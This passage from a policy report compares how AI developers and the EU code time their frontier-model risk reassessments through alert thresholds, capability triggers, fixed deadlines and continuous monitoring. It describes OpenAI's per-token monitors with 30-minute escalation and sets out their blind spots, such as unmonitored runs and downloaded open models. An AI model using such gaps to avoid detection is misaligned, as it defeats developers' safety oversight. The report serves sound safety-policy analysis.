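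Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to update the alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable. This is sensible when the original threshold was too low, but it means that the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level depends on the same experts who decide how close the model is to that level. For later versions of a model, Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment only if the model has become materially more capable and the company believes this could undermine its case for the model's safety.

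The European Commission's code requires the most explicit forecasts. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) has published a template policy with a section for these timelines.

Signatories must also act before proceeding with a model if they can reasonably foresee that its risks will soon become unacceptable, even if those risks are acceptable now. Their report on the model must list the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would fail. It must also describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. When they review their whole safety framework, which they must do at least once a year, they look 12 months ahead.

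For their most capable models on the market, signatories must update the report at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. They must also update the report whenever they have reason to think their safety case no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or a change in how people use the model. An unchanged model can still become more dangerous if attackers learn to use it better, and the report may go out of date if the developer doesn't notice.

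European rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following the code or in other ways.

### Triggers, monitoring and fixed dates

A capability trigger starts a new assessment when a model has changed enough to need one. In August 2026, after a few days of tests on its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The trigger came before the public release but after the model already existed, which can be too late for risks that arise during training and testing.

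Triggers work only if evaluators detect the change, and in many of Bova's simulations they didn't. A badly worded threshold can also delay the response. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's High threshold for cyber risk vague, and notes that AI might greatly help human hackers before it can automate their work. Even a clear threshold can become hard to apply. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its models remained below its threshold for automated research, and had to rely on more subjective judgements than it wanted.

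If a developer sets an alert well below the threshold, it has time to recover from a late detection, provided it knows how large the buffer is. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer as models scaled up. The company later acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that it could not predict buffers with confidence using its methods.

Continuous monitoring can detect problems without forecasting how quickly capability will grow. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert involves a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can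 confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

Monitoring detects harmful behaviour only once it has begun, and a period without detected harm is weak evidence about the risk of rare harms. Monitoring also misses activity that the developer does not or cannot observe. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not monitor every training run or other use of its models with tools, and developers cannot monitor everyone who has downloaded an open model.

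One reply is that small cases of misuse usually come before large ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that for models running on a company's own servers, people would probably notice the small cases first, and the company could then withdraw the model. This is persuasive for common cybercrime but much less so for biological weapons, where the first successful attack could be a catastrophe.

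A fixed deadline for reassessment limits how old an assessment can get, even when nobody notices a problem. But in six months, capability grows 1.8-fold if it doubles every seven months and about fourfold if it doubles every 89 days. Deadlines can also lower the quality of the work. Anthropic once finished an evaluation three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still improving their methods, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. More evaluators would also have reduced the rush, without doubling the maximum age of an assessment.

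It is better to calculate the date of the next assessment from each model's margin than to use the same interval for every model. With a four-month doubling time and the cautious allowances above, a tenfold margin supports an interval of six months, while a fourfold margin supports little more than two weeks. If evaluators can't repeat their work that quickly, the developer should strengthen its safeguards without waiting for the next assessment.
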